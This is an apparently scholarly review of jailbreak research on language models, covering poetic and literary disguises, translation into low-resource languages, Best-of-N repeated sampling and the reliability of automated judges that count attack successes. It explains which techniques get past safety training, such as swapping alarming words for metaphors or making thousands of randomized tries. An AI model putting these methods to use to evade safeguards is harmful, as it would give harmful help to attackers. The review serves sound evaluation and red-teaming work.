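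Schneier has the stronger argument. If such poems are easy to write, keeping these secret gives little protection, and it stops others from checking whether the request in a poem matches the one in its prose original. Outside checks would be especially useful because Icaro Lab itself ran all the experiments that extended its finding.

### From verse to other literary disguises

*Adversarial versification in portuguese as a jailbreak operator in LLMs* (Queiroz, 2025) is a commentary that calls for an experiment in Portuguese but reports none of its own. Queiroz points out that Portuguese has highly structured verse traditions and that models may have seen fewer safety examples in it, so the results in English and Italian may not carry over. Queiroz also criticizes the poetry study for treating poetry as a single thing, when a better experiment would vary meter, rhyme and line breaks separately.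 The article ends by predicting that experimental prose in the manner of James Joyce or Gertrude Stein could work even better than verse.

In another study, Icaro Lab wrote 40 short cyberpunk stories and asked models to analyze them with the method of Vladimir Propp, a folklorist who broke tales down into a fixed sequence of plot functions. The average attack success rate was 71.3% across the 25 models from the poetry study plus Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-5-nano, which had not given a harmful answer to any handmade poem, gave unsafe replies to 38% of the tales.

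This result is weaker than it looks. The study has no prose baseline, and the stories already contain the harmful material, so a model that analyzes one may only be repeating what the user supplied. Some tables cover only the ten most successful stories yet give the same overall average of 71.3%, so it is unclear whether that figure describes all 40 stories or only those ten.

The larger follow-up, *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (Galisai, Cifani and colleagues, April 2026), does have a baseline. It rewrote AILuminate requests as a folktale, a bureaucratic document, a fragmented text, a theological debate and a stream-of-consciousness memoir, and tested them on 31 models, most of them newer than those in the poetry study. The plain requests had an ASR of 3.8%, and the disguised ones about 55%. The rate for disguised requests varied by model, from 9.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 81.0% for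 Gemini 3 Flash Preview.

None of the five disguises is in verse. The Irish Times' *Fooling AI with poetry* (2026), first published in The New York Times, reports that poetic language tricked 31 AI systems. The article seems to confuse this benchmark with the earlier study of 25. The disguises also change more than style, since each gives the model a scholarly task, such as interpreting or translating the text. Theological debate worked best, at 64.7%, and the memoir, which is closest to Queiroz's experimental prose, worked worst, at 36.8%.

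The judges had instructions to mark doubtful cases as unsafe. This probably inflated the rate of unsafe replies for the disguised requests more than for the baseline, because obscure literary replies are harder to judge than plain refusals.

Five models clearly appear in all three studies, which makes it possible to follow the same model from one disguise to the next. Their success rates, in percent, were:

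| Model | Benchmark requests in prose | Same requests in verse | Handmade poems | Folktales | Five humanities disguises |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.3 | 0.6 | 10 | 33 | 25.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.8 | 8.9 | 50 | 57 | 55.6 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 3.9 | 23.3 | 65 | 77 | 59.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.1 | 43.4 | 70 | 88 | 63.6 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 11.5 | 49.6 | 70 | 94 | 61.5 |

Models that do badly with one literary disguise tend to do badly with the others, and their ranking stays nearly the same even though the requests and the judges' instructions differed. But the attacks' success rates vary widely between disguises. Haiku 4.5 almost never answered the benchmark verse, yet it answered about a quarter of the humanities disguises. Its resistance to verse therefore did not reflect a general ability to spot disguised requests.

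The researchers tested the models through programming interfaces, so these rates do not reflect any further protections that a finished product might add. Anthropic told the newspaper that Claude has several layers of protection and that getting past one does not get an attacker past the rest.

### Which features of a poem matter

Bisconti and colleagues could not say whether meter, rhyme or metaphor was responsible. Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues tried to find out in *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs* (May 2026) by changing one feature at a time. They used a single open model, Qwen3-14B, on which verse had raised the ASR from 10.4% to 46.9%. For each feature, they took 30 pairs of a poem and its matching prose request. They removed the feature from poems that had succeeded and added it to prose that the model had refused.

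On average, about 16% of the verdicts changed in each direction, and no single feature was necessary or sufficient for a jailbreak. Removing rhyme turned 5 of 30 successful poems into refusals, and adding it to prose produced 7 harmful answers in 30. To make those seven prompts rhyme, however, the researchers had to replace explicit words with milder ones, and they concluded that the milder words had made the difference.

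Sorokoletova and colleagues then tested vocabulary directly by moving the explicit harmful terms from the prose requests into the poems, and the outcomes changed. Substituting moderately neutral words had no consistent effect. They conclude that a successful poem combines accumulated stylistic oddities with softer, often metaphorical words in place of the alarming ones. This fits mismatched generalization if safety training has mostly taught models to refuse requests that contain certain words.

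The same study includes a comparison that partly addresses the missing baseline for the handmade poems. It used 20 pairs of poems and prose requests covering the same four areas of risk as the original 20 poems. Human labelers judged that Qwen3-14B gave unsafe replies to 7 of the poems and 6 of the prose versions. Twenty pairs are too few to rule out a moderate effect, but the result suggests that a high success rate for handmade poems may have little to do with verse.

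The study also examined the model's attention patterns, which record how strongly it draws on each part of the prompt while writing. A simple classifier could use these patterns to tell poems from prose with 98.5% accuracy, but classifiers for telling safe replies from unsafe ones were right only about 66% of the time. Sorokoletova and colleagues infer that the model recognizes poetry well and that this recognition is largely separate from its detection of harm. However, the poems were on average 3.3 times as long as the prose, and length alone may have made them easy to recognize.

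### Rewording that keeps the meaning

Poetry is "just one example", Bisconti told the newspaper, because a prompt can get past the guardrails in nearly any style. In August 2026, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, published results that contradict this for more ordinary changes of wording. They took 370 harmful requests from HarmBench and AdvBench and prepared four new versions of each:

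- a paraphrase, made by machine-translating the request into another language and back
- a Chinese translation
- an English sentence with some phrases in Chinese
- an indirect or hypothetical question, written by the model DeepSeek-V3

The targets were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, all from 2024 or 2025. Every model received the same texts, with the randomness in its replies set to zero.

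For each model and each type of rewording, Zhou and colleagues used McNemar's test. It ignores the requests whose outcome stayed the same and asks whether the remaining changes lean to one side. If rewording makes no difference, a request is as likely to go from safe to unsafe as the reverse, just as a coin is as likely to land heads as tails. On GPT-4o-mini, translation into Chinese made 24 requests unsafe and 2 safe. The probability of a split at least that uneven in 26 coin tosses is

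p = 2 × [C(26,0) + C(26,1) + C(26,2)] / 2²⁶ = 2 × (1 + 26 + 325) / 67,108,864 ≈ 0.00001

where C(26,k) is the number of ways to choose k tosses out of 26. Chance is therefore a very poor explanation, even after a correction for running 20 such tests.

That was the only significant increase. Of the 20 tests, 14 found no significant effect and five found that rewording made the model safer. On DeepSeek-V3, for instance, the ASR fell from 18.9% for the original requests to 6.8% for the indirect questions. The tests had limited power because typically only about 26 outcomes changed, so they would have missed a moderately uneven split. But they would very likely have detected an effect as large as the one in the poetry study.

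Zhou and colleagues mainly conclude that a benchmark with one wording per request underestimates a model's weakness. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, none of the four rewordings had a higher ASR than the original's 14.9%, yet 27.8% of the requests got a harmful answer in at least one of the five wordings. Different wordings succeeded on different requests, so the averages hid most of the differences between wordings. To rule out random variation in the replies, the researchers sent the original wording five times to two of the models, and no request that had first got a safe answer later got a harmful one.

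The instability also affected harmless requests. In a separate set of 250 safe prompts, each model refused between 6% and 18% only after they were reworded. Rewording seems to make models less predictable in general, without pushing them consistently toward harmful answers.

### Whether the harmful intent survives

Rewording can turn a demand for harmful instructions into an abstract question, and a harmless answer to that question doesn't show that the model resisted the original request. Zhou and colleagues therefore used a Claude model to check whether each new version kept the original's harmful intent. By this check, 94.1% of the mixed-language versions, 93.8% of the translations and 91.9% of the paraphrases kept it, but only 82.4% of the indirect questions did.

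About 65 of the 370 indirect questions had lost their harmful intent. The apparent protective effect on DeepSeek-V3 is a drop of about 45 requests, so softened requests could in principle account for all of it. The intent ratings are uncertain, because the Claude model that rated intent also judged the replies, and the human check did not cover intent.

The choice of models cannot explain why the August 2026 results differ so much from the poetry study's, because both studies tested Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the poetry study, verse raised the ASR from about 10% to 67% on Pro and from 8% to 66% on Flash. None of the four rewordings in the August 2026 study raised it significantly on either model. Zhou and colleagues used a stricter definition of harm and cut replies off at 256 tokens, but they did the same when testing the original wording.

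A more likely explanation is that the two studies changed different things. A translation or paraphrase usually keeps the alarming words, even if in another language, whereas a poem can replace them with images. Sorokoletova and colleagues found that this replacement affects the outcome. If so, Bisconti's claim about "nearly any" style is too broad, and a rewrite gets past the models by removing the familiar signs of danger.

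Rewriting the requests as poems may also have changed what they asked for, which would inflate the measured effect of verse. Bisconti and colleagues checked that each converted poem stayed in its category of harm, but a poem can do that and still ask for something more specific or more dangerous than the original. Sorokoletova and colleagues print the rewriting instruction for what appears to be the same set of poems. Besides a change of style, it requires the rewriting model to mask the request and make the poem ask for practical guidance. A vague prose request could therefore have become a request for instructions, and part of the rise from 8% to 43% would then come from the new content.

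One way to separate the two effects is to turn each poem back into plain prose, keeping everything it asks for, and test both versions. Sorokoletova and colleagues show a single example, in which Qwen3-14B answered the poem but refused the plain version. Other researchers would need the poems to repeat the comparison across the original 1,200 requests.

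## Human checks of the automated judges that count successes

Most published attack success rates come from automated judges, and a judge that counts useless answers as successes will inflate those rates. Human labelers can also disagree if they define success differently. Since 2023, researchers have repeatedly tested a simple attack that translates a harmful request into a language with little text online, and its reported success rate has depended heavily on how they defined success.

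### Translation into low-resource languages

Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, used Google Translate to put 520 AdvBench requests into 12 languages. They sent the translations to GPT-4, translated the replies back into English, and sorted them by hand with the three labels that Wei and colleagues had used. These are the results in percent for English, one mid-resource language (Bengali) and the four low-resource languages:

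| Language | Engaged with the request | Refused | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.0 | 99.0 | 0.0 |
| Bengali | 13.3 | 80.8 | 6.0 |
| Scots Gaelic | 43.1 | 45.2 | 11.7 |
| Zulu | 53.1 | 17.1 | 29.8 |
| Hmong | 28.9 | 4.6 | 66.5 |
| Guarani | 16.0 | 18.3 | 65.8 |

Yong and colleagues report a headline success rate of 79%, counting a request as a success if GPT-4 engaged with it in at least one of the four low-resource languages. They attribute this to mismatched generalization, meaning that GPT-4 had learned these languages without learning to refuse in them.

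GPT-4's refusals fell from 99% in English to 5% in Hmong, but two thirds of its Hmong replies were unclear. It often wrote nonsense, named the language, or translated the request into English. A reply only had to be on topic to count as "engaged", and nobody checked whether it would help an attacker.

### Grading whether an answer is useful

Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, tried to reproduce a Scots Gaelic example in which GPT-4 appeared to explain how to make an explosive. Yong's group had printed only the beginning of the reply. Souly's group collected three full replies from the same version of GPT-4. All three began in much the same way, but went on to advise the user to plan, gather materials, assemble and test, without giving any usable information about explosives. *How to evaluate jailbreak methods* (Bowen, Emmons and colleagues, 2024) later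 described the attack as "at best only partially successful".

One bad example cannot refute a 43% rate of engagement, but Souly and colleagues also ran a broader test. For the first version of their paper, they tried 27 attacks on 346 forbidden questions and graded the usefulness of the answers from 0 to 1. Every attack averaged below 0.5 on GPT-4, and translation into Hmong and Zulu scored among the lowest. Yong's group had tested the same version of GPT-4, so a newer, safer model does not explain the difference, although the two groups used different questions.

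Their grading method, StrongREJECT, gives a language model the original request, the reply and a rubric. The grading model marks whether the reply is a refusal (1 for yes, 0 for no) and rates how specific and how convincing it is, each from 1 to 5. After rescaling these ratings to run from 0 to 1, the score is

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

On StrongREJECT, a reply rated 2 for specificity and 3 for convincingness scores (0.25 + 0.5)/2, or about 0.38. A refusal scores 0. So does the reply to an "empty jailbreak", in which the model complies but produces nothing specific or convincing, and the attacker gets nothing useful. The average score is not a success rate, because an average of 0.4 could mean that 40% of the replies scored 1 and the rest 0, or that every reply scored about 0.4.

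The final version of the benchmark has 313 questions, chosen so that a person with internet access could answer each well within an hour. To validate the grading, the team paid five people to score 1,361 replies. On a 0-to-1 scale, a judge that only looked for refusal phrases scored replies an average of 0.48 higher than the humans did. The StrongREJECT rubric and the HarmBench classifier each scored them an average of 0.01 higher.

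Much of this accuracy came from easy cases. The reported errors imply that the humans gave about three quarters of the replies a score of zero, and the rubric rarely got those wrong. On the remaining replies, the rubric was off by 0.20 on average, and a smaller judge, fine-tuned to imitate the rubric, was off by 0.24.

Many jailbreaks may be empty because the attack itself makes the model's answers worse. Souly and colleagues gave GPT-4 harmless multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test. Its accuracy was 78% in the original English and below 50% when they applied the Hmong or Zulu translation attack. A poor answer to a translated request may thus come from the model's weak command of the language, or from a bad translation, rather than from its safety training. An attack that is empty today could become useful as models get better at these languages, unless they also learn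 to refuse in them.

### Later tests of translation

Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter (2025), in *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?*, tested six models in ten languages. These are the percentages of 200 plain HarmBench requests that got unsafe replies in English and in the three low-resource languages:

| Model | English | Bengali | Swahili | Telugu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
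| GPT-4o | 4.0 | 8.0 | 5.5 | 4.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.0 | 1.5 | 6.0 | 2.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 13.5 | 38.0 | 33.0 | 49.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.0 | 54.0 | 45.0 | 50.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 2.0 | 15.5 | 39.5 | 35.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 11.5 | 44.5 | 17.0 | 47.5 |

Translation made little difference to the two commercial models and a large difference to the four open ones. The pattern was similar on AdvBench, where GPT-4o gave unsafe replies to fewer than 1% of requests in every language. But GPT-4o was also the judge, so it graded its own replies. Native speakers checked 100 labels in each language except Swahili, and agreement was acceptable. Atil and colleagues did not grade usefulness, so some of the successes on the open models may be replies with no useful content.

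Marx and Dunaiski (2026), in *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages*, labeled every reply by hand instead of using automated judges. They tested seven commercial models in English and four African languages, using 47 requests that had passed a translation quality check. Only DeepSeek-V3 gave harmful answers to more than 10% of the translated requests, with 17.4% in isiZulu and 13.0% in Swahili. With so few requests, the Wilson interval for 17.4% runs from about 9% to 31%. Still, a 2023 test found a rate of 83% for GPT-3.5 in Swahili, so commercial models have almost certainly improved.

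Multi-turn conversations worked far better, but not because of translation. When the researchers replayed conversations that had already jailbroken other models, the rates in English were 53% to 84%, at least as high as in most of the translations. Marx and Dunaiski conclude that translation quality is the critical factor, because the average rate over all languages rose from 60% to 76% when native speakers corrected the prompts and carried on the conversations themselves. This evidence is weak, because the rate also rose by 15 points in English, where there was nothing to translate, and only Afrikaans had a larger gain. The speakers' freedom to adapt to the replies could explain most of the improvement.

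### An audit with 6,642 human labels

In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), researchers in Munich and Montreal examined whether automated judges remain accurate when attacks distort a model's replies. They took 100 HarmBench requests and four open models: Gemma 3 in 1B and 27B sizes, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 32B. They used five attacks:

- plain requests, sampled repeatedly
- GCG, the suffix search
- GCG-REINFORCE, a version of GCG that uses a judge's scores to guide the search
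- PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request
- Best-of-N, which sends many copies of a request with random changes to the characters and keeps the reply that a judge rates most harmful

People then labeled 6,642 replies from 1 (explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance), with 3 or more counting as harmful. The researchers labeled 2,370 themselves and paid outside labelers for the other 4,272. When the researchers reviewed 90 of the outside assignments, they agreed with the labelers 95% of the time on whether a reply was harmful. Unlike StrongREJECT, these labels measure compliance, not usefulness, so instructions that would fail in practice could still count as harmful.

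The researchers compared human labels with the verdicts of four judges: Aegis-Guard, the HarmBench classifier, JailJudge and Llama Guard 3. They used equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, so guessing would be right half the time. Many judges did little better than chance, and their accuracy depended on the model and the attack. On replies to plain requests, the HarmBench classifier was right 45% of the time for Llama and 58% for the larger Gemma.

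A judge can have low accuracy just because its threshold for "harmful" is in the wrong place. To check for this, the researchers calculated the AUROC, the probability that a judge gives a randomly chosen harmful reply a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect judge has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. For JailJudge on Llama's replies, the AUROC ranged from 0.48 for GCG-REINFORCE to 0.64 for GCG, so no threshold would make this judge reliable on these replies.

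The paper's finding that judges perform "only slightly better than a random coin-flip" applies only to a selected set of replies. To save money, the researchers first ran the fine-tuned StrongREJECT judge on everything and gave people only the replies it scored above 0.5. Every harmless reply in the sample was therefore one that StrongREJECT had already wrongly scored as harmful. The sample also lacked the plain refusals that make up most of a typical test and that judges usually classify correctly.

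The same selection weakens another of the paper's findings, that replies do not become more harmful as an attack's search goes on. The human ratings stayed flat among flagged replies, but a longer search could still increase the number of harmful replies by turning refusals into compliance.

The paper also contradicts itself about how many of the flagged replies were harmful. It reports 1,437 harmful replies (78%) and 5,205 harmless ones (22%), but those counts, which total 6,642, imply 22% harmful and 78% harmless. The printed percentages must be swapped, because the paper also says that the number of replies falls with each score level from 1 to 5. Levels 3, 4 and 5 together can therefore hold at most three fifths of the replies, which rules out 78% harmful.

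People therefore judged only about one in five of the flagged replies harmful. Best-of-N made up to 10,000 tries per request, enough for even a judge that rarely errs to flag many harmless replies, so this result does not show that the fine-tuned StrongREJECT judge is wrong about most replies in general.

### Correcting a success rate for precision

A judge's precision is the share of the replies it flags as successes that really are successes. The researchers corrected each ASR by multiplying:

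corrected ASR = reported ASR × precision

Suppose a judge flags 80 of 100 requests as successful attacks, for a reported attack success rate (ASR) of 80%. People then read the 80 flagged replies and find that only 20 are harmful. The judge's precision is 20/80, or 0.25, so the corrected ASR is 80% × 0.25 = 20%.

Correcting for the judge's errors can change which attack looks best. In the case the researchers highlight, Best-of-N had the highest reported attack success rate but the lowest after correction. An attack that collects many replies and keeps the one the judge scores highest will tend to select the judge's mistakes.

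Multiplying by precision removes false successes but does not add back real successes that the judge missed. In the example, the calculation assumes that all 20 unflagged requests were failures. If the judge had caught only 80% of the real successes, the true rate would be 0.20/0.80, or 25%. The audit cannot measure this error because nobody labeled the replies that the first judge marked as safe.

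### Eight evaluators on the same replies

In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) labeled complete sets of replies, including those that every judge considered safe. They ran GCG on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct with all 520 AdvBench requests. The first author alone labeled the 1,040 replies and found 48 successes (4.6%).

Eight evaluators from earlier papers agreed on 928 of the replies, rejecting 918 and accepting 10. This confirms that judges are far better than a coin flip on an ordinary set of replies, most of which are failures. But 39 of the 48 human-labeled successes were among the 112 replies on which the evaluators disagreed. The errors of four evaluators can be worked out in full:

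| Evaluator | Replies flagged | Flagged replies that the human also counted | Human-labeled successes missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | 68 | 41 | 7 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 65 | 45 | 3 |
| HarmBench classifier | 33 | 27 | 21 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 58 | 13 | 35 |

Correcting for precision can make an estimate less accurate. The HarmBench classifier's precision here is 27/33, or 82%, so the correction lowers its attack success rate from 3.2% to 2.6%, further from the human figure of 4.6%. This happens because the classifier missed more successes than it falsely counted.

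The choice of evaluator could also reverse a comparison between models. By the human labels, GCG succeeded about equally often on Llama 2 (4.2%) and Llama 3 (5.0%). OpenAI Moderation put the rates at 3.5% and 7.7%, which makes Llama 3 look significantly weaker. The HarmBench classifier put them at 4.4% and 1.9%, although this difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests. That classifier missed 14 Llama 3 replies to requests for misinformation, such as fake news. OpenAI Moderation, which takes only the reply as input, flagged 32 of Llama 3's refusals, mostly ones that mentioned bombs or other weapons.

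Other conclusions were less vulnerable to judge error. Every evaluator found that disabling the refusal direction inside a model succeeded more often than GCG, by 58 to 91 percentage points. Judge error is most likely to change a conclusion when the difference between two attacks or models is small.

Earlier groups had reported success rates between 13.5% and 56% for GCG on Llama 2. On the replies that Wan and colleagues collected, no evaluator gave either model a rate above 7.7%. Judge error therefore cannot explain all the disagreement, and the groups must also have differed in how they ran the attack.

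The evaluators disagree partly about what counts as harm. Llama 3 answered one request for fake news with an absurd story about pirates demanding a victim's underwear. Llama Guard 3 and OpenAI Moderation flagged the story for violence, while two other evaluators treated it as parody. Under the human labeling guideline, compliance was enough for requests about weapons or hacking, but fake news had to be plausible enough to do harm. The count of 48 successes reflects one person's judgment, and another labeler might reasonably draw the line elsewhere.

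Most researchers do not say where they draw the line between harmful and harmless replies. Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 papers on adversarial testing, 66 of which report an attack success rate (ASR). Only five developed their own definition of harm, 23 adopted one from earlier work, 18 left it to the judge model, and 23 gave none (a paper could fall into more than one group). The cutoff score can also change the ASR. When one judge scored replies from 1 to 5, counting scores of 3 or more gave an ASR of 4.6%, and counting only 5s gave 1.3%.

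### When two success rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that two attack success rates support a claim about which model is safer, or which attack is stronger, only if they meet two conditions. The first is conceptual coherence, which means that both rates estimate quantities that make sense to compare. Comparing an attack that gets hundreds of tries per request with one that gets a single try fails this condition, however good the judge is. The second is measurement validity, which means that the requests and the judge measure those quantities accurately.

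Using the same judge for both models does not guarantee validity. The expected ASR is

E(ASR) = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

where α is the true success rate, TPR (the true positive rate) is the share of real successes that the judge flags, and FPR (the false positive rate) is the share of failures that it flags by mistake. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two equally vulnerable models, each with α = 0.5, and a judge that is right 80% of the time on both. Model A nevertheless gets an expected ASR of 46% and model B one of 60%.

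The judge's error rates follow from these figures. On model A, it catches 76% of the successes and wrongly flags 16% of the failures:

0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.46

On model B, it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%:

0.90 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.60

The judge's overall accuracy is the same because fewer misses on B offset the additional false alarms. The 14-point gap comes entirely from the judge's errors.

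Automated judges make different errors on different models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite earlier work in which two judges often misclassified one of Claude 2.1's safe behaviors as harmful but rarely made this error with other models. A researcher testing whether a weakness recurs across designs could therefore mistake a difference in writing style for a difference in safety.

### The proposed remedies and how well they work

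The most direct remedy is to collect several flagged replies per request before counting a success. If a quarter of flagged replies are real successes, one flagged reply is weak evidence, but the chance that at least one of five is real would be 1 − 0.75⁵, or 76%. The true figure is probably lower, because replies to the same request are not independent. *A Coin Flip for Safety* shows that confidence rises with more flagged replies. However, collecting them can take many more tries, which also give the attack more chances to succeed.

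Adding more judges did not help in that audit. On some requests, nearly all the judges agreed on the wrong verdict. One judge that was right 59% of the time overall was right only 30% of the time when the other three were wrong, so its mistakes overlapped with theirs. The researchers collected 971 of the hardest replies into JudgeStressTest, a set that can be used to identify bad judges but does not make them more accurate.

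They also propose ReliableBench, the 41 of their 100 requests on which the judges were most accurate. Average accuracy rises to 70%, from either 57% or 53% (the paper gives both figures). The gain is modest, and probably overstated because the researchers picked the requests using the same labels they used to measure accuracy. A test limited to requests that are easy to judge also cannot detect weaknesses on the others.

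Wan and colleagues recommend that researchers state their definition of harm, check the judge against a small labeled sample, report the exact judge and cutoff, and consider using more than one judge. They did not test whether this advice improves published results, but in their comparison a second judge would have revealed that the ranking of the two Llama models was unreliable. A GPT-4o prompt that stated its criteria for harm agreed best with the human labels, but the prompts also differed in other ways, so the stated criteria may not be the reason.

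Chouldechova and colleagues want researchers to report a judge's errors separately for each model and attack, and to correct for them statistically where they differ. Rearranging their equation gives the correction:

α = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

The corrected success rate is (0.46 − 0.16)/(0.76 − 0.16) = 0.5 for model A and (0.60 − 0.30)/(0.90 − 0.30) = 0.5 for model B, so the false difference disappears. Multiplying the observed rates by precision would instead give 38% for A and 45% for B, so half the gap would remain.

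The fuller correction is exact here because the error rates are known. In practice, researchers have to estimate them from labeled replies, including replies the judge marked safe. If successes are rare among the replies marked safe, researchers have to read many to find enough successes, which is why the Munich and Montreal team skipped those replies. Labeling them is feasible on a small scale, as when one person labeled all 1,040 GCG replies for Wan and colleagues.

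## Asking the same question many times

When an attacker can try a request many times, each extra reply is another chance for the model to comply and for the judge to make a mistake. Two tests of the same model can therefore produce very different success rates just because one allowed more tries.

### Why a model refuses once and complies the next time

A chat model gives every possible next token a score, and the software that runs the model usually draws one token at random, favoring high scores. The probability of token i is

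P(i) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

where z is the score and T is the temperature, a setting that controls how much replies vary. Suppose a reply can open with only two tokens, one leading to a refusal and one to compliance, and the refusal has a probability of 95% at T = 1. The odds of a refusal are then 19 to 1. Halving the temperature squares the odds to 361 to 1, and the model complies about 0.3% of the time. Doubling it takes the square root, and the model complies about 19% of the time. At temperature 0, the software always takes the highest-scoring token.

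*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) measured how often this randomness changes the verdict. Larsen sent 876 undisguised requests from AdvBench and HarmBench to each of four open models with 7 to 12 billion weights. Each model answered every request 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures, and Claude 3.5 Haiku labeled the replies as refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. For 18% to 28% of the requests, depending on the model, the 20 replies did not all receive the same label. When only the seed changed, the label changed for an average of 7.8% of requests at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1.

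Many of these flips were between a refusal and a hedged answer. When Larsen counted partial compliance as refusal, the overall flip rate fell from 24.9% to 11.4%. Responses to requests for copyrighted text varied by far the most, while responses to requests about self-harm hardly varied, so responses seem to be least consistent where the harm is debatable.

Flips at temperature 0 are surprising, since the output should not be random at that setting. Larsen attributes them partly to tiny rounding differences in the graphics processors. Llama 3.1 8B gave identical replies in all five runs for 73% of requests, but Qwen 2.5 7B for only 18%. The judge also added noise by giving different labels to the same text for 9 of the 154 requests where all five Qwen replies were identical.

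Larsen recommends at least three replies per request. On Llama 3.1 8B, a single reply matched the majority verdict of all 20 replies for 92.5% of requests, and the majority of three replies matched it for 95.1%. But the majority verdict is a poor standard for an adversarial test. A request that the model answers 4 times in 20 would count as refused, although an attacker could expect an answer within about five tries.

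Much newer models are also inconsistent, at least on tasks that involve no jailbreak. *BARC-Bench* (2026) gave four AI agents five attempts at each of 110 harmless requests that could lead to risky actions. The agent running on GPT-6 Astra did best. The other three, running on Claude Fable 5.1, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro, each made at least one unsafe attempt on most of the tasks.

### The chance of at least one success

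If a single try succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. The chance that n independent tries all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a model refuses a request 99% of the time, the chance that it answers at least once in 100 independent tries is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

The judge's errors add up in the same way. Suppose a model never gives a harmful reply, but the judge wrongly flags 1% of its replies. After 100 tries at each request, the judge will have flagged at least one reply for 63% of the requests, and the safe model will get the same score as the unsafe one. Real judges tend to repeat their mistakes on the same requests, which would reduce the inflation, but a judge that looks accurate on single replies can still produce badly misleading scores over many tries.

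Chouldechova and colleagues found an unfair comparison of this kind in a 2023 study of Llama 2 13B. An attack that varies the model's sampling settings had scored 89%, against 31% for GCG. But the first attack could choose from 392 replies per request, while GCG had only one. If each try had a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 independent tries would succeed about 98% of the time.

They also tested repetition alone, sending each plain request to Llama 2 7B 50 times at temperature 2. The judge flagged at least one reply for 83% of the requests. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had scored 88% on the same requests. However, these were the 160 requests that include harmless questions about dating apps, so some of the 83% does not reflect safety failures.

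In a related experiment with 100 other requests, raising the temperature barely changed the success rate of single replies, except at the highest settings. But it clearly increased the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 tries. At higher temperatures, more requests had a small chance of success on each try instead of almost none, and that chance adds up over many tries.

### Best-of-N jailbreaking

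*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that relies on repetition. A program makes random surface changes to a request, such as scrambled letters and odd capitalization, sends it, and repeats this with new changes until a judge flags a reply as harmful or the tries run out. The researchers tested 159 HarmBench requests with up to 10,000 tries for each. They then read every flagged reply and discarded those the judge had flagged by mistake, but they counted even incomplete answers as successes.

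The tests covered Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Pro, Llama 3 8B, and a version of Llama 3 8B protected by circuit breakers, a defense that acts on the model's internal activations. The attack success rate after 10,000 tries was 89% for GPT-4o, 78% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and about 50% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and the protected Llama. A single plain request succeeded 0.6% of the time on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and never on Gemini 1.5 Pro. These models are now old, and their rates don't show how vulnerable current models are.

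The random changes helped. With 500 tries on three of the leading models, altered prompts succeeded on 3.5 to 22 times as many requests as repeating the original prompt did. But the successful prompts were unreliable. When the researchers sent them again to the same model at temperature 1, they worked only 15% to 46% of the time, depending on the model. This is to be expected, because the program selected prompts that had succeeded once, perhaps by luck.

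Best-of-N therefore works on every model tested, even though its individual prompts often fail when repeated. The models were also vulnerable to much the same requests. Hughes and colleagues ranked the requests by the number of tries each needed, and the rankings for most pairs of models had a correlation of 0.6 to 0.8. The exception was the protected Llama, whose rankings had a correlation of only 0.3 to 0.5 with those of other models, which suggests that its defense changed which requests were vulnerable as well as how many.

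### Why the success rate follows a power law

Hughes and colleagues found that the success rate rose roughly according to a power law:

−log(ASR) = a · N⁻ᵇ

Here N is the number of tries, and a and b are constants fitted to each model. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the ASR was 41% after 100 tries and 78% after 10,000, which corresponds to b ≈ 0.28. At that value, each tenfold increase in tries cuts −log(ASR) roughly in half, and the curve gives an ASR of about 62% at 1,000 tries.

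The formula for independent tries gives a very different curve. If every request had the same p, an ASR of 41% after 100 tries would leave 59% of requests without a success. After 1,000 tries, that share would fall to 0.59¹⁰, or 0.5%, and the ASR would be 99.5%.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, resolved the discrepancy using the same data. The independence formula does hold for each request separately, but requests differ in p, so the overall rate is an average:

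ASR(n) = 1 − (1/m) Σᵢ (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ

where m is the number of requests. Suppose half the requests have p = 10% and half have p = 0.1%. After 100 tries, nearly all of the easy requests have succeeded but only about 10% of the hard ones, for an ASR of 55%. Putting the average p of 5.05% into the formula would give 99%. The easy requests drop out early, and progress then depends on the hard ones.

Schaeffer and colleagues proved that the average follows a power law with exponent b only if the density of requests near p = 0 is proportional to pᵇ⁻¹. Llama 3 8B did not fit the power law because Best-of-N succeeded on every request within the allowed tries, which left no long tail of very hard requests to slow the curve.

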